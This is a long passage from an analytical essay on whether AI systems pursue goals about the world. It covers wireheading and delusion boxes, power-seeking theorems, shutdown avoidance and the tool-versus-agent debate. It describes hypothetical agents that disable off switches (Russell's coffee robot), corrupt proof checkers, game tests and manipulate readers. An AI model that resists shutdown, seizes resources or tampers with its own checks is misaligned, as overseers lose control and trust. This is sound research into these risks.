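Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a certain pattern of observations, which it can fake, and for one that tries to predict its observations correctly, which it can make trivial to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from faked observations. Ring and Orseau present these as arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume ideal agents that have already explored enough to know about the box.

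As a remedy, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then compute utility from the state of that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than what he can see, so a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

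His first formal example has three switches. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the state of the third. The switches follow a pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that something breaks it. The agent can also replace its two readings with any values it likes. If $p$ is the probability that the hidden switch is on, the agent's expected score is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$. The agent can be almost certain of the hidden switch while it watches the other two, but if it fakes their readings, it loses track, and in the long run its guess is no better than a coin toss. Faking the readings lowers the expected score, so the agent doesn't do it.

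Like the solver, Hibbard's agent computes its utility in a model. But unlike a route planner, which gains nothing by checking its map, the agent compares actions partly by how well it will know the state of the world afterwards. This gives it a reason to keep its model accurate, which brings it much closer to having a goal about the switches themselves.

Hibbard showed this only in two examples, and he names several limits. If the environment is fully predictable, the agent has no reason to keep observing it once it has learned the pattern. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has a model, and the description may match nothing in the model it learns, which brings back de Blanc's problem. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard adds that the remedy needs an accurate model, though an agent with an inaccurate one has more basic problems,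 since it can endanger itself by mistaking one object for another, even without deluding itself.

An agent that is still learning its goals can also tamper less directly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts that a utility function on the model's state removes the incentive for direct self-delusion, but warns that such an agent may shift the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. For instance, a household robot that is unsure how clean its owner likes the kitchen might avoid asking, in case the owner wants it very clean.

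### Proving a theorem with the world's resources

A mathematical goal seems to be the best hope of avoiding trouble over definitions, because nobody would have to define happiness or paperclips. A participant in the 2013 discussion suggested that an AI's task might be to find a proof of some theorem X, "possibly using resources from the external world", with a simple mathematical rule for how likely each possible world is.

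A solver looking for a proof searches over strings of symbols. Its objective function gives 1 to a string that a proof checker accepts and 0 to any other, and the search stops at the first 1. If the system can also use outside resources, the candidates become actions, such as buying computers, instead of strings, and the system needs a model of the world to compare them.

Another participant turned the proposal into a film plot. The AI enslaves humanity to build microprocessors, until the hero proves the theorem with pen and paper and shows the proof to the AI, which prints it and halts. Someone replied that the AI wouldn't halt, because it could never be completely certain the proof was correct. The hardware that checked the proof might be faulty, or the checker might have a design error. A second checker might raise the AI's confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The gain is tiny, but if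 the objective contains nothing else, there is nothing to weigh against it. A designer could penalize the use of resources, but would then have to define "resources" in terms of the world, the sort of definition the example was supposed to avoid.

The counter-reply was that the system would sooner corrupt the proof checker. Because a proof is not a known state of the world, the programmer would have to specify a physical event instead, and the easiest one to specify is the checker printing "valid". The system can predict fairly well what interfering with the checker would do, but to predict which string a larger computer would print, it would have to do that computer's work itself.

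That last point is only partly convincing, because people buy faster computers expecting better results without knowing what the results will be. But Demski and Garrabrant confirm that the theory here is incomplete. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which isn't true of a system that is still looking for a proof.

The two replies describe systems with different objectives. If the objective is that the checker prints "valid", tampering is the easiest solution, and the system may well stop afterwards. If the objective, in Hibbard's manner, is that the theorem really has been proved, tampering is pointless because it makes the evidence worse, but the system has a reason to go on checking. So the remedy for tampering makes it harder to get the system to stop. The counter-reply also included the practical point that a model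 which starts from the laws of physics needs an enormous amount of computation. Restricting the model to the mathematics makes the search much faster and also removes most of the unwanted options.

### Goals in ordinary language

One critic in the 2012 debate thought all of this rested on a confusion. The critic argued that in working AI software, a utility function is a mathematical function that a solver can maximise. The utility functions in arguments about AI risk are about the real world, are stated in English, and may have no formal definition. The critic added that building a machine with this second kind might take a breakthrough in the philosophy of mind. Someone replied that the vagueness only meant that difficult work remained.

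The objection has held up quite well as a claim about formal definitions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues from biology that values are so complex and largely implicit that no mathematically defined utility function can capture them. De Blanc's method got as far as a five-square corridor, and nobody has since written a function that picks out paperclips in every possible model of the world.

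But developers of general agents didn't need one. They trained neural networks to predict enormous amounts of text, trained them further on human feedback and scored tasks, and then put the goal in the instructions. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), which is about agents for research in cosmology, describes how such an agent chooses its action $a_t$ at step $t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}_{t-1})$$

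Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a high-level goal, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools, and $\mathcal{C}_{t-1}$ is the context so far, such as earlier results. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a language-model agent, the model supplies that rule. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no maximum over actions and no sum of rewards. When somebody asks the agent to get a passenger to the airport, the words go into $\mathcal{G}$, and the trained network makes some actions more likely than others without the program needing a formal definition of "airport".

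This third step deals with much of the reference problem in practice. Hibbard suggested that designers might specify a goal with text or pictures. For example, if the agent should protect John Smith's health, they might give it his name and description. Hibbard assumed some algorithm would match these to the agent's model. Trained models now do that kind of matching well enough for everyday use.

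Understanding a goal is different from having it. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in a 2024 note on his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which argues that human values are complicated. He explains that this complexity matters for making an AI want the right things, and that the essay did not predict that advanced AI would fail to understand human values, as some readers had thought. A language model's ability to explain what a user meant is therefore only weak evidence about what its training has made it pursue.

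### What would the system do if its actions had different effects?

Experiments can show what a system's behaviour depends on, even if the system has no written objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

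In the first example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, that is evidence that it is an agent and that its goal is the cheese.

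Whether a system passes the test can depend on what we count as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, so it fails. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by trial and error, the training process passes, but the finished policy is no longer updated and usually fails.

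*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly because it reads the rules, while the table gives terrible moves. A chess engine that searches is like the minimax program, although an engine such as Stockfish would also need a new scoring network to play well under changed rules, since its present one learned from ordinary chess.

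So a chess engine can pass the test for effects inside the game. Suppose its owner wires the computer to switch off whenever the engine wins. This changes the effect of a winning move, but the engine's state space doesn't include the computer, so the engine plays the same moves and fails the test for effects on the world. Kenton and colleagues similarly warn that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables one includes.

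A language-model agent can pass the test for effects on the world. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes one that works with business records. It changes a field, looks for changes that it didn't make, and adds a rule to a list, for example that editing the quantity of an item also changes the total price. When the system's rules change, the agent can add, refine or retire rules. The language model isn't retrained, and all the learning is in the list. An agent that uses such a list to choose its edits will choose differently when their effects change.

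The test also shows that a system can adapt to its effects on the world even when its objective is defined inside a model. Some researchers had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the records would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole therefore adapts to how it influences people, even though each recommendation only maximises predicted clicks. A user model built in some other way might avoid this.

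The hardest thing to establish about a trained general agent is which goal it has, if any. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its software passes a set of tests. The resulting agent might aim to produce working software, to pass tests, or to get a reviewer's approval. As long as the tests are good and the reviewer is careful, it would do the same things in all three cases, so researchers couldn't identify its goal from the training record. One experiment, based on the approach of Kenton and colleagues, would be to break the link between the tests and working software, make sure the agent knows, and watch whether it still tries to pass them. But researchers have to think of a possible goal before they can test for it, and a result under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

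Some systems may not have a stable goal for such experiments to reveal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that people tend to explain any capable system they don't understand by assuming that it pursues a goal. This assumption may work well enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it is much less reliable for extreme situations.

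## Why a goal about the world gives reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown

Shutdown is the extreme situation that writers on AI risk discuss most. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that even a harmless-sounding chess robot would resist attempts to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued more simply that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off.

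The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a goal, a model in which shutdown makes the goal less likely to be achieved, and the ability to choose its actions accordingly. It doesn't need to fear death or love power. For the same reason, it has grounds to acquire energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and to keep its goal from being changed. A robot that loves books has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it into a robot that burns them, because its future self would then burn books.

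The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea in *The superintelligent will* (2012). The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones: survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested, with many hedges, that existential catastrophe might therefore be the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could benefit from more hardware, and people might get in its way.

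### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They worked with a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, and the agent tries to maximise

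$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value, and if $\gamma$ is 0.99, it counts for 97%. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total discounted reward. $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is that expected total for an optimal policy starting from state $s$.

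Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, so they average over reward functions drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

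A small case shows how this works. An agent stands at a fork. One action leads to a state called "off", where it stays for good. The other leads into a room, and from there the agent can move to any one of three end states, *a*, *b* and *c*, where it also stays. Someone draws a reward for each state independently and evenly between 0 and 1. "Off" gets a random reward like the others, so some of these agents would be glad to be off. Once we divide both totals by the same constant, the agent avoids "off" if

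$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{room}) + \gamma \max\{R(a), R(b), R(c)\} > R(\text{off})$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the reward for passing through the room hardly matters, so the agent heads for the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy avoids "off" for three quarters of reward functions. With 99 end states in the room, it would avoid "off" for 99% of reward functions. The room's POWER is the average of the best of three draws, which is 0.75, while the POWER of "off" is 0.5.

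For other discount rates, the chance of avoiding "off" is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. An agent that cares only about the next step ($\gamma = 0$) is equally likely to choose "off" or the room.

The theorem doesn't require an even distribution or independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the other 18 favour the room. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, among the shuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller.

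The proof assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case $\gamma = 1$. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, after a relabelling that swaps states in pairs, and neither set may share states with the agent's other long-run possibilities. When $\gamma$ is lower, the whole region behind one action must contain a copy of the region behind the other, which is harder to satisfy.

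Shutdown is an easy case, since "off" is a single state that the agent cannot leave. "Game over" in Pac-Man is the same. Most reward functions favour staying alive in that game, even those unrelated to its normal score, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

POWER isn't always worth seeking, though. In another example from Turner and colleagues, the state with more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3) is on the best route for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They also state that the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

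### The chess engine again

Instrumental convergence applies to a chess engine inside the game. Shannon's formula gives points for extra pieces and freedom of movement, although neither is the aim of chess. A queen is useful in both a quick attack and a long endgame, and it would usually still be useful if the aim were to get a pawn across the board. But a good engine gives up its queen if that forces checkmate, and in losing chess, where the first player to run out of pieces wins, a queen is a disadvantage.

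The chess engine has no preferences about anything outside the game, as the off switch example showed, because its model contains no such states. The agent at the fork could avoid "off" only because its model included "off". Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goals have meaning only within its search space, so no amount of computing power could lead it to tactics outside that space. This is correct about chess engines, but Omohundro was discussing systems that pursue a goal by acting in the world, and a robot of that kind has a much larger search space.

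Suppose a programmer adds one more "move" to the engine's list, "connect a second computer", along with a model in which connecting it makes every later move stronger. The same search will now acquire hardware whenever that is worth a turn. Extra speed alone would not have this effect. The argument therefore turns on what the state space and the objective cover, not on how strong the optimiser is. (Strength matters a great deal once they cover the world, because a stronger optimiser will find more ways to stay on.)

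The argument applies only if the state space and the objective are both of the right kind. A program that manages a data centre may well have its own server in its state space, but if its objective is a low electricity bill, the best plan could be to turn that server off.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between the claim that something would be useful to have and the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which Bostrom's thesis conflates. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become one because it would take time and they would likely fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and develop new technology on the way, however useful the technology might be.

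Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the case for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Likewise, an agent that would find power useful might not pursue it that far, because it might also care about other things.

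Gallow also tests the thesis by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires. In a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds some biases towards keeping the same desires, leaving less to chance, and choosing options that offer more choices later, as in the room with three end states. But the bias towards more choices doesn't always favour survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with playing roulette, so random desires will often favour playing. Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", although it contains grains of truth.

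One reply is that these models contain little like earning money or buying computers, actions taken only to be in a better position later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence that covers such actions better. Tarsney counts situation A as more powerful than situation B if the agent could bring about everything in A that it could in B, with the same probabilities, and more besides. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being dead. Free information does too, because the agent can ignore it.

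Real options are seldom so easy to compare, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will prefer the first option, while an agent that only wants to bring one about will prefer the second. We therefore cannot say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

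Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. It may predict little in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people are far from that level. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals by treating the human ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal, but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict behavior.

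### Counting states, and systems that nobody trained to perfection

The three-quarters result depends on counting "off" as one state and the room as three. Thorstad imagines replacing "off" with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and the room has three, three quarters of agents go to Dreamland by the same calculation. Either engineers could make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second conclusion, which counts equally against the original result.

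A defender of the theorem might answer that likely goals rarely depend on how sheep are counted but often depend on what happens in the world. That seems right to me as common sense, but it relies on knowledge about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such knowledge.

Shuffled rewards raise a similar doubt. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would multiply the number of shuffles that produce a criminal, but none of this makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. Upbringing shaped Thorstad's values, just as training shapes an AI's. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

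Their theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training rarely produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the system from one outcome to another. This answers the objection about optimality but leaves open which settings developers will choose. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) limits the prediction to policies that optimise the reward they were trained on.

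It is far from clear that language models do. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this was a conversation, not a long task with real tools. Experiments can test an agent's behaviour more directly, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

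### Utility functions with safe content

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a 2024 model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't rely on random goals. In the model, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice, and that it cares only about what is likely to follow, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do better while running, and cause shutdown if it expects to do better switched off, so in either case it doesn't leave the decision to people.

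A designer could try to make the assumption about tampering false by using a utility function that covers the agent's own actions as well as the state of the world. For example, a trading program could score 1 for copying the most profitable trader's next trade if that trade is legal, 1 for doing nothing if it isn't, and 0 otherwise. This program maximises a utility function, and fraud never raises its score. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

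This weakens a common argument that any capable AI must become dangerous because it must maximise utility. Omohundro supported the premise with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. The example gives a good reason to have consistent preferences, but no reason for those preferences to be only about resources or the far future.

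Omohundro doubted that built-in aversions would hold, because a system with an aversion to changing its own code might build another system to do it. That could well happen if the aversion covered only what the system did directly, but an agent that also objected to the result would have no reason to look for a workaround. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. Developers do know something about those preferences, because they choose the training. But it is much easier to train a trading system for profit than for legality, because a firm can measure profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

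### Restricting the goal

A short horizon weakens the incentive. In the worked case, the share of agents that avoid "off" falls from 75% to 62.5% when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and to 50% when it is 0. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* likewise treats power-seeking as a consequence of long-term goals rather than of intelligence. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for a factory that will take a year to build, but it still has a reason to prevent a shutdown in the next ten minutes. How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of a step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps more than a third of its value. Those 100 steps take ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and over three months for a system that takes one step a day. Many of the jobs people want agents to do require long horizons.

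An agent with a bounded task, such as fetching one cup of coffee, doesn't need unlimited resources, but it still has a reason to avoid being switched off. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described in Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, a robot sent for coffee disables its off switch so that nothing can interfere with the errand. Although one cup is enough, the robot can still increase its expected utility by making delivery more likely. If there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and its utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, disabling the switch raises its expected utility from 0.98 to 1.

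A penalty for delay, as in Gallow's milk example, would rule out building a factory first, but perhaps not disabling the switch on the way out. The designer could instead let the robot accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The ordinary trip to the kitchen would then be good enough, but so would a trip that starts with disabling the switch, and the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

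A goal that mentions only the answer is the strongest of these restrictions, provided that the system also searches only over answers, as a route planner does. The restriction stops working if the search includes actions, as with the theorem prover that could buy computers. Marvin Minsky's imagined machine, which turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, would have to search over such actions.

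It also matters whether the "answer" is a value in a model or a physical record. Omohundro warned against giving a chess robot the goal of a high number in the register that counts its wins, because it could raise the number without playing. The register is part of the world even though it is inside the computer, and cutting the power might erase it. A robot with this goal could therefore have a reason to prevent shutdown even if it no longer played chess.

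## What the usefulness of solvers does and does not show about agents

The reasons for gaining resources and avoiding shutdown apply to machines that pursue goals in the world, so it matters whether anyone will build powerful ones. A common argument that somebody will goes roughly like this:

1. AI gets more useful every year.
2. People build things that are useful.
3. So people will build more and more powerful AI.
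4. Powerful AI pursues goals in the world, and most goals give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. So people will build dangerous AI.

The meaning of "AI" changes between steps 1 and 4. Much of the traditional evidence for step 1 comes from solvers, such as route planners, chess engines and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. In step 4, "AI" means an agent with a real-world goal. The fact that protein prediction is enormously useful is not in itself a reason to expect such an agent.

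What's missing is a premise that agents are useful beyond what their component solvers provide. Let $U_A$ be the value of having an agent do a job, and let $U_S$ be the value of giving the same solvers and models to people, who then decide what to do and do it. The argument needs

$$U_A - U_S > C$$

where $C$ is the extra cost of building and supervising the agent, including the damage it can be expected to do. Better solvers raise both $U_A$ and $U_S$, so they need not widen the gap between them.

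Suppose that chemists need ten years to find a certain drug without software, two years with a good solver, and 23 months with an agent that runs the whole project. AI has saved about eight years, but only one month of that comes from using an agent, and a laboratory might well decide that a month isn't worth the risk. In emergency braking, by contrast, nearly all the value comes from letting the system act, because nobody can read a recommendation to brake and act on it in time. The premise can therefore be true of some jobs and false of others. Even where it is true, a useful agent isn't necessarily dangerous. The danger depends on the agent's goals and on how much of the world its plans can cover.

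### Google Maps and the planning oracle

Karnofsky raised the missing premise in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that would reliably be good for people. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum page that reprints this part of the critique, begins with the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky then described two sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and some alternatives, whereas the agent executes A.

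Programmers usually write the calculating step separately, so they can choose whether the program displays its result or acts on it. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought that a general AI in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, because people could look at a plan before anything happened. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI meant to prevent human suffering that comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases, and a person shown both could easily choose the second.

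Karnofsky also complained that the Institute assumed what it needed to prove. People had often referred him to Omohundro's work for an argument that advanced AI would have goals. But in his 2008 paper, Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Under that definition step 4 holds, but Google Maps doesn't count as AI, so its success can't support step 1.

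Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that AI would have to improve itself. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. The second was that AI would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He didn't really deny this, but said that it called for security measures against those people, who were unlikely to wait for a theory of Friendliness.

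Yudkowsky answered that a "planning oracle", his name for Karnofsky's tool, would need much the same internals as an agent. It would need a predictive model of the world and some way of locating the user in it, whether it displayed a plan for curing a disease or carried the plan out. He said that claiming Friendliness experts could help only with agents was like claiming that someone who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company.

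The oracle also could not simply be a larger version of Google Maps. A general planner has too many possible plans to check them all, so the plan it returns depends partly on its objective and partly on which plans its search finds easily. Researchers took about 30 years to work out the maximum number of moves needed to solve a Rubik's cube, even though a computer can check any proposed solution exactly. They spent 15 years proving that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

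This is a good argument that a powerful tool would be hard to build safely, but it doesn't show that the tool would be an agent. In one way it supports Karnofsky, because if tools and agents share most of the difficult machinery, they might also share most of the usefulness.

His point about explanations is more troubling. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will even fold as predicted. The designers might therefore require plans that users can understand, but then the program has to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader.

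In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. In $f(x) = h(g(x))$, the candidate $x$ is now a piece of text, and $g$ predicts what a person will do after reading it. Because the state space now includes the reader, a harmful message can get a high score.

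Yudkowsky's example applies to a program that searches over explanations. Karnofsky wanted his tool to display results by a fixed procedure with no objective of its own, just as a map program draws its line the same way whichever route it selects. Neither of them settled whether a fixed procedure could ever explain a plan as complicated as a cure.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* bears most directly on the missing premise where it discusses ordinary software. Karnofsky had written that practically all software can run as a tool, and usually does. Yudkowsky replied that a computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mix without a person's approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He wrote that the software that deals with people is "selectively visible", so we forget about the rest. I think he was right, and this is evidence that requiring a person's approval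 often isn't worthwhile. But all his examples are narrow, so they show that automation is worthwhile, not that it is worthwhile to build a general system with goals about the world.

### A version of AIXI that only prints

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact proposal, using Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. He imagined a practical approximation of AIXI that would compute the best policy but have no code for carrying it out. The program would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about what the policy would do. If the answers looked dangerous, the programmers would change the objective and run it again. They would automate more of the process only after the policies had looked safe many times. He thought this was better than working out a theory of safety before having anything to test.

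Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can optimise only its inputs, and that its candidate programs might represent the world in any terms, from atoms to something no person would recognise, so it would have nothing to print that a user could read. He also doubted that a program could answer "What will the effects be?" without knowing what people care about, because every action has too many effects to list. If a plan frees up storage by overwriting everyone's music, a system that doesn't know people value music may leave that out of its answer.

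Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded hard, but thought programmers had dealt with similar ones before. He pointed out that Google Maps also has limited inputs, and that he couldn't have understood a dump of its calculations, but the map on the screen lets him see what it predicts and why. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far less complex than a brain. He added that even the winning entry in a competition to predict film ratings for Netflix was a blend of 107 algorithms, and that it would be very hard to find out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that the winning team did have good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations, and said he might look into it.

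By then they were partly arguing about method. Yudkowsky complained that everyone in such debates has a favourite analogy, such as the industrial revolution, natural selection or Google Maps, and concludes that AI must turn out the same way. He preferred to take a specific design and work out what it would do. His objection seems fair, but it also applies to his own list of software that acts without asking, which is an argument from analogy too. They narrowed the disagreement but did not resolve it. Karnofsky still wanted to know why AI would need proofs of safety before anyone ran it, when most ordinary software had not needed them.

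### What does the whole add to the parts?

Other critics went further and argued that the agent was the least useful part of the system. One of them, who posted on LessWrong as Dmytry, described a program that improves an aircraft wing by repeatedly running a fluid simulator. Dmytry thought people heard about such programs and then imagined one that would improve a wing in the real world just as easily. The second program would need to build a model, relate it to actual wings, optimise within the model and then get the wing made.

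Dmytry also objected to replacing the word "intelligence" with "really powerful optimization process". The phrase suggests to many readers something that forces its surroundings into a state fixed in advance. That describes the AI in the frightening scenarios, but not a program that designs circuits, or most people. Karnofsky made the same complaint about Omohundro's definition.

In 2013 another critic, private_messaging, turned this into an argument about usefulness. To plan well, an agent needs an algorithm that finds good solutions and an algorithm that builds models, and each is valuable without the other. Searching for a cancer drug in a cell model, for example, doesn't require an agent. The critic said that connecting the two algorithms into something that has goals of its own comes late and doesn't add "any novel problem solving capacity whatsoever". The critic compared this to the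 birth of a perfectly selfish mutant with an IQ of exactly 100 in a society of trained specialists, where nobody would have much reason to care.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had worked on decision theory, asked the critic whether this meant we would never have AI that could produce a cure and deliver it to everyone who needed it. The critic thought such a goal made sense only if specifying it took less work than achieving it some other way, and added that it is much easier to test a plan in a model than to make anything happen in the world. Wei Dai then said he would use a very powerful optimiser to search for a neural network that reproduced a particular person's behaviour, perhaps from chat logs, and use it to help design a safe AI. The critic predicted that the search would find a network that had more or less memorised the logs, so Wei Dai would get useless answers and the world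 would be fine.

Wei Dai agreed that most mistakes would not be fatal, but he worried that not everyone with access to the optimiser would be careful. He asked whether the critic was assuming that nobody would be tempted to build an AI that makes models and optimises over them in a closed loop. The alternative was to assume that such systems couldn't work or couldn't compete. In replying about the mutant, the critic was in effect betting that they couldn't compete.

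The critic was right that attaching a motor to a solver doesn't improve its answer to a single, fixed problem. But a lot of work consists of many searches, each of which depends on what happened after the last one. Suppose a solver proposes a chemical, and a laboratory test shows that the model was wrong. A person who revises the model and starts a new search once a week would complete 52 rounds in a year, while a program that did this every hour would complete 8,760. (I've invented these schedules, and most experiments take longer than an hour.) With the same solver, the program could learn far more in a year.

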